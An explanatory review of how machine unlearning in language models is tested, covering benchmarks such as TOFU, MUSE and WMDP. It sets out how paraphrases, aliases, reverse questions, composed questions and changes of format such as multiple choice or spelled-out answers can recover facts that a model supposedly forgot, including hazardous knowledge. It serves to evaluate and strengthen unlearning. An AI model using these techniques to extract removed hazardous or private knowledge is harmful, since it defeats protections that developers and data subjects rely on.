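# Testing machine unlearning with paraphrased, reverse and composed questions

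## What it means to make a model forget a fact

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. Most of the work discussed here concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large collections of text and pick up many facts in the process. Some of those facts are private or come from copyrighted works. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and that right may extend to models trained on that data. Developers also have their own reasons for unlearning, such as removing knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

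A fact is harder to delete from a language model than from a database, where each record sits in one place. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's storage of knowledge as "distributed and redundant", meaning that training spreads a fact over many of the model's numerical weights, and the model may have more than one way of using those weights to produce it.

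### Triples, forget sets and the retrained model

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several existing language models (trained them further) on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details about 100 fictitious people. One of these facts, that Camila Flores has a child named Wyatt Ross, is written as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). The fact that someone wants a model to forget is called the target fact.

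*Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) adopts a common working definition, under which a model has a fact if it correctly predicts the object when given the subject and the relation. So a model has the target fact if it answers "Wyatt Ross" when asked who Camila Flores's child is. The definition is convenient but narrow, because it considers only questions that go in one direction, from subject to object.

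An unlearning method usually starts from two sets of examples, a forget set whose content the model should lose and a retain set whose content it should keep. For a single target fact, the forget set might be one question with its answer, and the retain set might be the other 699 facts about the families.

The most straightforward way to unlearn is to train a new model on the retain set alone. Choi and colleagues call this exact unlearning, and call methods that need less computation approximate unlearning. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining as by definition the best approach, but often intractable in practice. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as often prohibitively expensive. Developers may also have to retrain repeatedly as new requests arrive. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points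 out that the GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so a developer could face a new training run every month.

The retrained model is still the usual point of comparison, and researchers can get one without the compute needed to pretrain from scratch. They fine-tune one copy of an existing model on the forget and retain sets together, and another copy on the retain set only. They then apply the unlearning method to the first copy and compare the result with the second, which was never trained on the forget set. This works only if the existing model had not already been trained on the forget material, which is why so many experiments use invented people or recent news.

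### How the methods work

In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the general problem as minimising $\ell_f + \lambda\,\ell_r$. Both $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ are losses, numbers that training is meant to reduce. $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten the forget set, $\ell_r$ is low when it still performs well on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight $\ell_r$ gets. Many of the methods below differ mainly in their choice of $\ell_f$.

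Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the right answer less probable, such as "Wyatt Ross" after a question about Camila Flores's child. It does this by increasing the loss, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness then falls quickly to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

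Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats each forget-set answer as a response to avoid and measures progress against the original model. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the changing model gives to the answer, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the original model's probability, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the forget set. The gradient of this loss equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the push fades. It fades slowly: with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues use, about two-thirds of the push remains when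 the answer has become a thousand times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

To train a model towards refusal, the trainer fine-tunes it on forget-set questions paired with replies such as "I don't know", usually alongside ordinary training on the retain set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used 100 versions of the reply. Its loss has no term for the old answer, which becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely.

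*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which acts on the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. RMU pushes the states produced by forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, while keeping the states for retain-set text close to those of the original model. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes this as randomising the representations during fine-tuning. The later layers then receive little useful information when a prompt concerns the forgotten subject.

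To unlearn with a task vector, the trainer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts the original's weights from the copy's. The difference represents the direction the weights move when the model learns that material. Subtracting a multiple of it from the original weights moves them the opposite way.

In-context unlearning works through the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. It doesn't change the weights, so they still hold whatever they held before. It suits people who can query a model but cannot modify it. Maini and colleagues class it as "a form of prompt engineering" that gives no real privacy.

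### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

Maini and colleagues built TOFU by having GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. A model learns all 4,000 pairs through fine-tuning, and the task is to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

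TOFU scores free-text answers partly with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears, in order, in the model's reply. Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 on the author questions after fine-tuning, but it had scored 0.36 before training on any text about these authors, so the score without any knowledge of them is not zero. TOFU also measures the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A third measure, the truth ratio, divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true one, after adjusting for length. For an author of historical fiction, it compares the probability of a false answer such as "Romance" with that of the reworded true answer.

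TOFU's main metric, forget quality, compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a model trained only on the retain set. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value counts as good forgetting. None of the four baseline methods reached 0.05 when the task was to forget just 1 per cent of the authors.

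TOFU rewords the answers but keeps the questions as they were in training. Maini and colleagues themselves note that an unlearning algorithm might change a model's outputs only around a particular query.

MUSE tests unlearning on real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions that GPT-4 wrote from the passages, such as what position an MP has taken up. It scores both with ROUGE. It also runs a membership inference test, which uses the model's losses to predict whether a text was in its training data, and compares the result with that of a retrained model. The remaining criteria, which concern the developer, are performance on the retain set and how well the method handles large forget sets and repeated requests.

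WMDP consists of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which Li and colleagues wrote as a stand-in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. The model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy, and a successful unlearning method brings the model down to about that level without lowering its scores on general tests. The methods train on related scientific papers and computer code rather than on the questions, so WMDP, unlike TOFU, tests the model in a form it did not meet during unlearning. However, the choice of a letter reveals little about what the model would write in a free-form answer.

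### Ways of reaching the same fact

All these benchmarks give each fact few chances to show itself. Even a small fact about one family offers many more.

| Kind of test | Question | Answer | Facts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is Camila Flores's child? | Wyatt Ross | the target fact |
| Paraphrased | What is the name of the son or daughter of Camila Flores? | Wyatt Ross | the target fact |
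| Reverse | Who is Wyatt Ross's mother? | Camila Flores | the target fact, from object to subject |
| Composed, passing through the target fact | In what year was Camila Flores's child born? | Wyatt Ross's year of birth | the target fact, then Wyatt Ross's birth year |
| Composed, ending at the target fact | Who is the child of Xavier Ross's wife? | Wyatt Ross | (Xavier Ross, wife, Camila Flores), then the target fact |
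| Deduction from retained facts | Who is Wyatt Ross's father? Who is Camila Flores's husband? | Xavier Ross, both times | (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross) and (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) |

Wu and colleagues instead name both people in the question and ask for the relation. They test the target fact by asking "Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores?", and the answer is "Child". A model could fail that question and still answer "Wyatt Ross" when asked who Camila Flores's child is.

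The reverse question needs careful wording. "Whose child is Wyatt Ross?" has two right answers, because he also has a father. Asking for his mother leaves only one, but it introduces a new relation, which the model may have learned as a separate fact. A wrong answer also doesn't necessarily mean the model has forgotten the fact, because models that learned a fact in one direction tend to fail on it in the other, which is known as the reversal curse.

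A composed question relies on an entity it doesn't name, called the bridge entity. In the question about the year of birth, the bridge is Wyatt Ross. Nobody asked the model to forget when he was born, so a correct answer matters only because it suggests the model can still connect Camila Flores to her child. Choi and colleagues use questions of this type, such as asking for the birthplace of Tesla's CEO after the model has unlearned who the CEO is. They acknowledge that people may disagree about which of these answers the model should forget. In the question about Xavier Ross's wife, the bridge is Camila Flores, and the answer is the name the model should have forgotten. Shah and colleagues use this second type. After the model has unlearned Stephen King, they ask who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.

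The two questions in the last row do not touch the target fact at all. But Wu and colleagues include a rule by which a woman's husband's child is also hers, and from the two answers anyone who applies it arrives at Wyatt Ross. (In life a stepmother would break the rule. They lay it down for their invented families.)

### Three standards of success

Whether a model has forgotten Camila Flores's child depends on what counts as forgetting, and the literature uses at least three standards.

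Under the least demanding definition, a model has forgotten a fact if it stops correctly answering the tester's questions about it. The result applies only to the questions the tester asked.

Under the retraining standard, unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like one trained without the forget set. A model fails if it still reproduces material from that set or assigns it an abnormally low probability, because a retrained model would do neither.

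The strictest standard, no recoverable information, requires that nobody can recover the fact from the model, whether by asking in another way, deducing it from what the model retains, running a relearning test (brief further training to see whether the fact returns) or reading the model's internal states. One successful recovery shows that the model doesn't meet this standard, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it does, because another attempt might work.

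Suppression means the model no longer gives the answer to some questions, though the information may still be in its weights. Removal means the weights no longer hold the information in recoverable form. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar distinction and warns against treating the two as interchangeable, but it uses "removal" to mean removing the influence of particular training data on the weights, which is closer to the retraining standard. Removing all of that influence can still leave the information in the model if it learned the same thing from other data.

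The standards are easy to confuse. Shah and colleagues require an unlearned model to be indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set, and then conclude that it should fail to identify who wrote *The Shining*. That follows only if nothing else in the training data reveals who wrote the book.

Lee and colleagues' results on the Harry Potter books show that the standards can lead to different conclusions. Their forget set is the novels, and their retain set is a fan-written wiki about the same stories. On questions about the novels, scored by ROUGE on a scale of 0 to 100, the model trained on both sets scored 59.4 and the model retrained without the novels scored 28.9. Gradient ascent and NPO, each used without training on the retain set, lowered the score to 0.

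Judged by the tested questions alone, gradient ascent and NPO succeeded completely, with scores of 0, while the retrained model scored 28.9. Under the retraining standard, which defines success as matching the retrained model, both methods fell far short because they also scored 0 on questions about the wiki, where the retrained model scored 74.5. The retrained model still contains any information that the wiki shares with the novels, though some of its 28.9 may reflect only chance overlap in wording. Whether information about the novels can be recovered from the models that scored 0 remains unknown, because MUSE does not examine their internal states.

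The same split appears in the family of Camila Flores. A model retrained on everything except the statement that Wyatt Ross is her child meets the retraining standard by construction. But it has still learned who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is, and the omitted fact can be deduced from those two.

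## Paraphrases, aliases and changes of question format

A tester may be able to find out whether a model still connects Camila Flores with Wyatt Ross by asking about her child in another way, without deducing anything. The question can change in three ways and still ask for the same fact in the same direction, from Camila Flores to Wyatt Ross. Rewording changes the words and grammar, as when "child" becomes "son or daughter". Renaming replaces her name with another one that she goes by. A change of format gives the model a different task, such as filling the gap in "Camila Flores is the mother of ___", picking the right name out of four, or writing a paragraph about her family.

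Replacing a name with a pen name requires the model to know a second fact, whereas shortening it to "C. Flores" does not. To say when Richard Bachman was born, for example, a model must know that Bachman is Stephen King, so the question resembles a composed one. Shah and colleagues found that aliases can bring back facts that a model seemed to have forgotten.

A paraphrased question can also be a poor test if it contains more information than the original. *SAUL* (2026) instructs a language model to paraphrase the TOFU questions without changing their meaning, answer or question type, and without adding or removing information. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, forbids new facts, answers and answer choices in its rewrites.

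Under these rules, "Which boy did Camila Flores have with Xavier Ross?" is not a paraphrase, because it reveals the child's sex and probably his surname. A model with no knowledge of Wyatt could guess "Ross" and get half of the two-word answer right, which would raise its ROUGE score. Putting the same question to a model retrained without the fact would show how much the clue helps. *Cascade* (2026) separates such cases by asking for each of 400 TOFU facts in the original words, in a paraphrase, indirectly, with a partial clue, and with an explicit request to reconstruct the answer. But its headline score averages the five categories equally, so the strict paraphrase contributes only a fifth of it.

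### Why forgetting may or may not carry over

Different prompts use many of the same weights, so unlearning one wording will usually affect others. How far the effect reaches depends on what the training changed. If two wordings produce the same internal representation of Camila Flores, and the model then uses the same step to retrieve her child, weakening that step affects both. But training can also lower the loss by changing only how the model responds to a certain kind of prompt. A model might learn to reply "I don't know" to questions about Camila Flores and still complete a fill-in-the-blank sentence about her. Or it might learn to avoid the tokens for "Wyatt Ross", which doesn't directly stop it from choosing the letter B when he is option B in a multiple-choice question.

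A low score on paraphrased questions after unlearning is also weak evidence of forgetting if the model already answered them badly before unlearning. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU, applied eight unlearning methods to remove a tenth of the data, and scored the answers by ROUGE on a scale of 0 to 1. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.908 on the forget-set questions in their original wording but only 0.522 on paraphrases. A model retrained without the forget set scored 0.381 and 0.348. The gap between the two models therefore shrinks from 0.527 on the original questions to 0.174 on the paraphrases. Part of the drop may come from ROUGE, which gives lower scores to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

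With that caveat, forgetting carried over to the paraphrases in these tests. None of the eight methods left a model that did noticeably better on the paraphrases than on the original questions. The NPO model scored 0.286 on the original questions and 0.230 on the paraphrases. The model trained to refuse scored 0.028 and 0.033 respectively, so its refusals carried over almost completely.

Other researchers report the same on TOFU. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) finds that diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words over several steps, score high on paraphrased forget-set questions before unlearning and near zero afterwards. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that detects questions close to the forget set and redirects the model's internal states as it answers. In a small Llama model, the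 original and paraphrased questions gave identical curves on every measure. The detector evidently recognises the topic in either wording, so the result shows suppression that generalises well but is little evidence of removal.

Some types of paraphrase make a supposedly forgotten answer more probable than others do. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied SimNPO, a variant of NPO, to three model families. It then compared types of English paraphrase on shared questions, counting a win for the wording that made the correct answer more probable. Paraphrases that changed a modal verb won 67.6 per cent of the time, and those that changed word order won 41.7 per cent. But the modal-verb paraphrases had won 77.7 per cent of the time before unlearning, and only 28 questions had one. The ranking therefore seems largely to reflect which wordings worked best before unlearning. The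 differences between paraphrases are also a reason to judge a model by its worst paraphrase, as *Learning What to Forget* (2026) does, rather than by its average.

### From questions to blanks and letters

Changes of format cause more trouble. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the term "form-dependent bias" for cases where the effect of unlearning depends on the form of the training examples and often doesn't extend to other expressions of the same knowledge. Ye, Zhang and Wu tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on facts about 200 famous people in four formats: an ordinary question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model must spell out character by character, which forces it to produce different tokens for the same answer.

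Two of the methods, refusal training and direct preference optimization (DPO), trained on question-answer pairs. DPO teaches the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer. Gradient ascent and NPO trained on running text about each person.

The score is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The table shows the percentage by which this score fell in Llama-3 for the people to forget and, in brackets, for the people to keep.

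| Method | Question | Spelled-out answer | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58 (48) | 19 (14) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) |
| DPO | 49 (33) | 12 (6) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) |
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 15 (4) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 17 (5) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) |

The fairest comparisons are between the first two columns and between the last two, because each pair tests the same knowledge. Ordinary questions and blanks cover different facts, so a gap between those columns may be partly due to that difference.

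Refusal training looks strongest on ordinary questions, where it made the right answer 58 per cent less probable for the people to be forgotten. But it also made the right answer 48 per cent less probable for everyone else, so much of what the model learned was to refuse questions in general. When the same model had to answer multiple-choice questions by choosing a letter, the training had almost no effect on either group.

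Gradient ascent and NPO were more selective, and their effect carried over from running text to questions and fill-in-the-blank items. But more than half of the effect disappeared when the model could answer with a letter, and nearly two-thirds disappeared when it had to spell the answer. Ye and colleagues infer that these methods may suppress particular tokens without removing the underlying knowledge.

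Guessing explains part of the multiple-choice result. A model that knows nothing still gives each of the four letters a probability of about 25 per cent, so its score cannot fall to zero as it can on fill-in-the-blank questions. Llama-3 began at 71 per cent. Gradient ascent brought it down to 57, about 31 per cent of the way to chance, and refusal training brought it to 67, about 9 per cent of the way. Allowing for guesses narrows the gap between the formats but does not close it.

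In Mistral, NPO cut the probability of the correct spelled-out answer by 80 per cent for the people the model was supposed to forget and by 72 per cent for those it was supposed to remember. Most of the drop therefore came from the model becoming worse at the spelling task. Without the comparison between the two groups, the result would seem to contradict the one for Llama-3. On multiple choice, NPO's effect was under 4 per cent.

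Ye and colleagues also propose a method that edits one layer so that the model treats one person as another. It might then answer a question about Stephen King as if it were about Donald Trump. In Llama-3, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 71 per cent on questions and 60 per cent on fill-in-the-blank items, but by only 24.5 per cent on multiple choice. So a method designed to work regardless of format still leaves much of the difference between formats. It is unclear how large these falls should be, because it would be expensive to retrain Llama-3 without text about Stephen King and measure its score.

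### Recognising an answer and producing it

A multiple-choice question keeps the fact and its direction but puts the answer in the prompt, so the model only has to select Wyatt Ross from the options. It might do so because it retains his full name, or because it retains only the surname of Camila Flores's husband and no other option is a Ross. Including three other people named Ross among the options would make a much harder test of the same fact.

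If the model fails to name him unaided, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may have forgotten him, may be refusing, or may no longer write sensibly about his family. Fan and colleagues found a clear example of the last problem when they compared twelve methods on WMDP's biosecurity questions. NPO and RMU reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy to 28 and 27 per cent, little better than guessing. On one sample question, both unlearned models chose the same wrong letter. When they had to write out the answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote an irrelevant phrase.

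The models' scores for possible next tokens explain the difference. NPO had pushed all four letters to nearly the same score, close to zero, and ranked meaningless tokens far above them. RMU had kept the letters as plausible answers but changed their ranking. Judged by accuracy, both models appear to have forgotten equally well, but the NPO model's accuracy is near chance because its output has broken down on these prompts. The NPO model scored 46 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 60 per cent for RMU, and did much worse than RMU on tasks that require written answers.

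Methods that teach refusal have the opposite problem. Fan and colleagues found that these methods appeared weak when measured by multiple-choice accuracy, while their results on written answers varied widely, with DPO doing best. Ye and colleagues' table also shows small multiple-choice effects. The scoring rule helps explain both findings, because taking the most probable letter as the answer gives the model no chance to refuse.

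However, Fan and colleagues' written test still gives the model the question's four options, and two worked examples show it how to reply with an option's letter and text. A second model then judges whether the reply implies the correct answer. The study therefore compares two ways of scoring recognition, and neither measures what the model would recall unaided.

Testing both recognition and recall can sometimes distinguish forgetting from a failure to recall. A model that cannot name Wyatt Ross but reliably picks him out from other Rosses probably retains some of the information. If it fails at both but still writes coherently, it is more likely to have forgotten him. If it responds to either test with gibberish, the result is inconclusive.

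### Facts learned in several wordings

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied how the model learned each fact, whereas the studies above varied only the test. They fine-tuned models on TOFU and on the invented families that include Camila Flores, presenting each fact in either one wording or three. For example, "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" might appear alone or with rewordings such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". They then unlearned some of the facts by gradient ascent or task vectors, using wordings absent from the original training. They tested the result with wordings absent from both stages, so any forgetting they found had carried over from one wording to another.

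The paper's main score summarises how much retain-set knowledge is left as forget-set knowledge is removed. A value of 0.5 means the model loses both at about the same rate.

The facts to be unlearned were harder to remove when only they had appeared in three wordings, and easier when only the facts to keep had. When every fact had three wordings, unlearning worked better than when every fact had one. The difficulty seems to depend on how firmly the model learned a fact compared with the facts around it, since several wordings did not always make a fact harder to unlearn.

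Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more structured way, which unlearning can then target. Their experiments don't separate the benefit of varied wording from that of repetition, because a fact given in three wordings also appears in three training texts.

They found a larger obstacle when one passage contained both facts to forget and facts to keep. Scores then stayed near 0.5 in all but one of the main comparisons, so the algorithms hardly distinguished the two. Results improved when the whole passage was to be forgotten, or when each fact had its own sentence. The benchmark datasets often teach each fact separately, whereas a real biography might give Camila Flores's birthplace, husband and child in a single sentence, so the benchmarks may make selective forgetting look easier than it is.

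### When the words are far away

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, go further from the original wording. They test whether measures of forgetting give the same verdict on the forget set as on new sentences that are related in meaning but distant in embedding space. (An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar words or meanings tend to get similar lists.)

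To make the sentences, the method fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set and generates text that continues from that set. It then rephrases the text repeatedly, favouring words to which the fine-tuned copy assigns higher probability and moving the text's embedding away from those of the forget set. It keeps a sentence only if the sentence is fluent, its embedding is far enough from those of the forget set, and fine-tuning has raised its probability by a set margin. A hundred sentences are enough for a test.

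They ran seven measures on 18 unlearned models, which combined three base models, two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU) and three forget sets (a fantasy novel, toxic comments and biological texts). In 77 of the 126 comparisons, or 61.1 per cent, the average score on the new sentences differed from that on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. In 68 of those 77, the new sentences looked less thoroughly forgotten. The novel accounted for 38 of the 77, the biological texts for 22 and the comments for 17, out of 42 comparisons each.

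The new sentences may not contain the same facts. The filter checks that training on the novel makes a sentence more probable, which could happen because the sentence repeats an event from the book or only because it shares the book's names and style. Jia and colleagues also checked the sentences' topics. Judged by vocabulary, 87 per cent of the sentences fell into the novel's five largest topics. A method based on embeddings classed 63 per cent as outliers, but when they added the other novels to the comparison, 90 per cent fell into groups dominated by the target novel. These checks show that the sentences are connected with the book, but they don't establish that any sentence states or implies a particular fact from the forget set.

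So the sentences test related knowledge and should not count as paraphrases. Jia and colleagues limit the test to cases where the aim is to remove broad knowledge, for copyright or safety reasons, and exclude the deletion of exact personal data. For removing broad knowledge, they recommend sets of examples that all entail the same piece of knowledge, though their own method does not guarantee such sets.

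The gap may also not measure knowledge left behind by unlearning. The model itself generated the new sentences, and they passed a fluency test, so they may score as familiar whatever happened to the novel. Testing a model trained only on the other books would help settle this. An earlier experiment in the paper, which uses fan fiction instead of generated sentences, has a clearer problem. The model had trained on both the fan fiction and the novel, but only the novel was in the forget set. A measure designed to detect training data should therefore still detect the fan fiction after unlearning.

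When the direction of the question stays the same, the evidence that forgetting spreads is strongest for close rewordings that call for the same kind of answer. Even there, TOFU overstates the spread, because models that learned one wording answer the others poorly before any unlearning. Forgetting spreads much less when the answer takes another form, such as a letter or a spelled-out name. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri avoid TOFU's problem in the experiments where they teach the model every fact in three wordings. In those experiments, forgetting does spread to wordings the model has never seen, but the scores are generally only around 0.6 or a little above, which means the model also loses a good deal of what it should have kept.

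## Reverse questions

The paraphrases and formats in the previous section all name Camila Flores and ask for her child, Wyatt Ross. Unlearning methods usually train on questions in this direction too. A reverse question names Wyatt and asks for his mother, to test whether the model also forgets the fact in the direction left out of training.

### Relations with one answer in reverse

How much a reverse question can reveal depends on the relation. Marriage is symmetric, so reversing a question about Camila Flores's marriage to Xavier Ross only changes the order of the names. The relation between a country and its capital is one-to-one, so "Which country has Paris as its capital?" has a single right answer. Citizenship is many-to-one. Millions of people are citizens of France, so a model that has forgotten one citizen's nationality can still answer the reverse question by naming another. The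 child relation can be one-to-many, and if Camila Flores has several children, the direct question "Who is Camila Flores's child?" is ambiguous.

A reverse question with many right answers, such as "Who is a French citizen?", gives misleading results however the tester scores it. If only the target's name counts as correct, a model that names another French citizen appears to have forgotten the target. If any French citizen counts, a correct answer is no evidence that the model remembers the target. The tester can add details until only one person fits, but the model may then work out the answer from those details.

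### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in a 2023 paper of that title. They fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then asked who directed the film. The models failed, giving the right name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It named the parent of a given celebrity 79 per cent of the time, but the celebrity child of a given parent only 33 per cent. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son.

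A simple explanation is that models are trained to predict the next token. A sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington and ends with her film trains the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Real facts are less clear-cut because the training data may contain them in both orders, though few texts about Mary Lee Pfeiffer start with her.

Newer models show a smaller gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they treated the entity that came first in the article as the subject and wrote direct and reverse questions, each in two wordings. They used a language model with web search to discard any fact whose questions had more than one answer. They also gave each model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the object appears. If the model could then supply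 the object, they counted the fact as encoded, meaning that the model has stored the fact, whether or not it can recall it in other contexts.

When it answered without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded in response to direct questions and 74 per cent in response to reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. In multiple-choice form, however, nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

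Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. That is plausible for Wikipedia facts, which probably also appeared in the opposite order in the training data. It doesn't apply to Berglund's invented directors, whose names and descriptions appeared in only one order. If those models had stored the association in reverse, the right name should have been more probable than a random one, and it wasn't.

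*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looked for the reason inside smaller models. It compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of training that hide parts of a sentence and make the model restore them. In one, the model can use the words on both sides of the gap. In the other, an ordinary left-to-right model takes the sentence with a gap as input and outputs the full sentence. The training data included many facts in both orders, but the test facts only in the forward order.

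Models trained on next-token prediction gave almost no correct reverse answers, while those trained to fill gaps in the text got between 16.7 and 100 per cent right, depending on the dataset and the method. When Coda-Forno and colleagues stopped hiding the first entity, so that the model never had to predict it, the score fell to zero on all three datasets where they tried this. The models learned to answer in reverse only if some of their training required a prediction in that direction.

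They then compared a model's internal states just before it answered the forward and the reverse question about the same fact. If the model stored the fact as one unit, these two states should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts, but they were far apart. They also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads internal states, to test whether the difference between a fact and its reverse could be distinguished from the difference between that fact and another fact. For the left-to-right model, the probe could not separate reversals from unrelated facts. For the other model, it mostly confused reversals with facts about the same entity. Both results are consistent with a model that stores the two directions as separate entries.

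The evidence for separate entries is only suggestive. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, the distances are averages over 20 facts, and a linear probe would miss a nonlinear link between the two directions. Some distance is also to be expected because the model is about to write a different name in each case.

The two papers are compatible. A model trained on a fact in both orders may store it twice, with one copy harder to recall. Unlearning that trains on direct questions could then weaken the forward copy and leave the reverse one in place. Because of the reversal curse, failure on a reverse question is evidence of forgetting only if the model could answer that question before unlearning.

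### When the unlearning data runs one way

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning with reverse questions in its benchmark, SUITE, which covers four real topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, with three kinds of question for each fact. The direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" The reverse question gives the answer and asks for the topic, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" The indirect question also asks for the number of seconds, but replaces the name with a description, such as the disaster of January 1986. A fact counts as revealed if any wording of a question elicits it.

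Two training corpora were used to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the Challenger disaster. One is modelled on LKF, an earlier benchmark. Its forget set consists of the 25 direct questions and rewordings of them, with no reverse questions. The other, the SUITE corpus, adds 25 reverse questions and a much more varied retain set. Neither corpus contains indirect questions.

The methods include NPO and RMU, which earlier sections describe. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model towards a refusal, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' revision of it. The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that each model revealed.

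| Method | Direct-only corpus: direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | SUITE corpus: direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

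After training on direct questions alone, the NPO model revealed 4 of the 25 facts in response to direct questions and 23 in response to reverse questions. The RMU model revealed one fact in response to direct questions and all 25 in response to reverse questions. Testing with only direct questions would have made both methods look fairly successful.

Not every method shows this gap, though. After unlearning with GradDiff, reverse questions recovered only two facts, but the share of retain questions that the model answered correctly fell from 51 to 24 per cent. JensUn and JensUn++ also kept most facts from being recovered in reverse, and they did far less damage to other knowledge.

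The RMU model trained on the direct-only corpus had apparently learned to produce gibberish whenever a question contained the capitalised word "Challenger", whatever the question was about. Peleg and colleagues asked the models ten harmless questions containing the word, for example about the car that Dodge makes, and this model answered all ten with gibberish. When the same questions spelled the word with a small c, it gave plausible (though often wrong) answers. A reverse question cannot contain the word, because the word is the answer, and an indirect question also leaves it out. This would probably explain RMU's jump from 4 per cent on direct questions to 80 per cent with indirect questions included.

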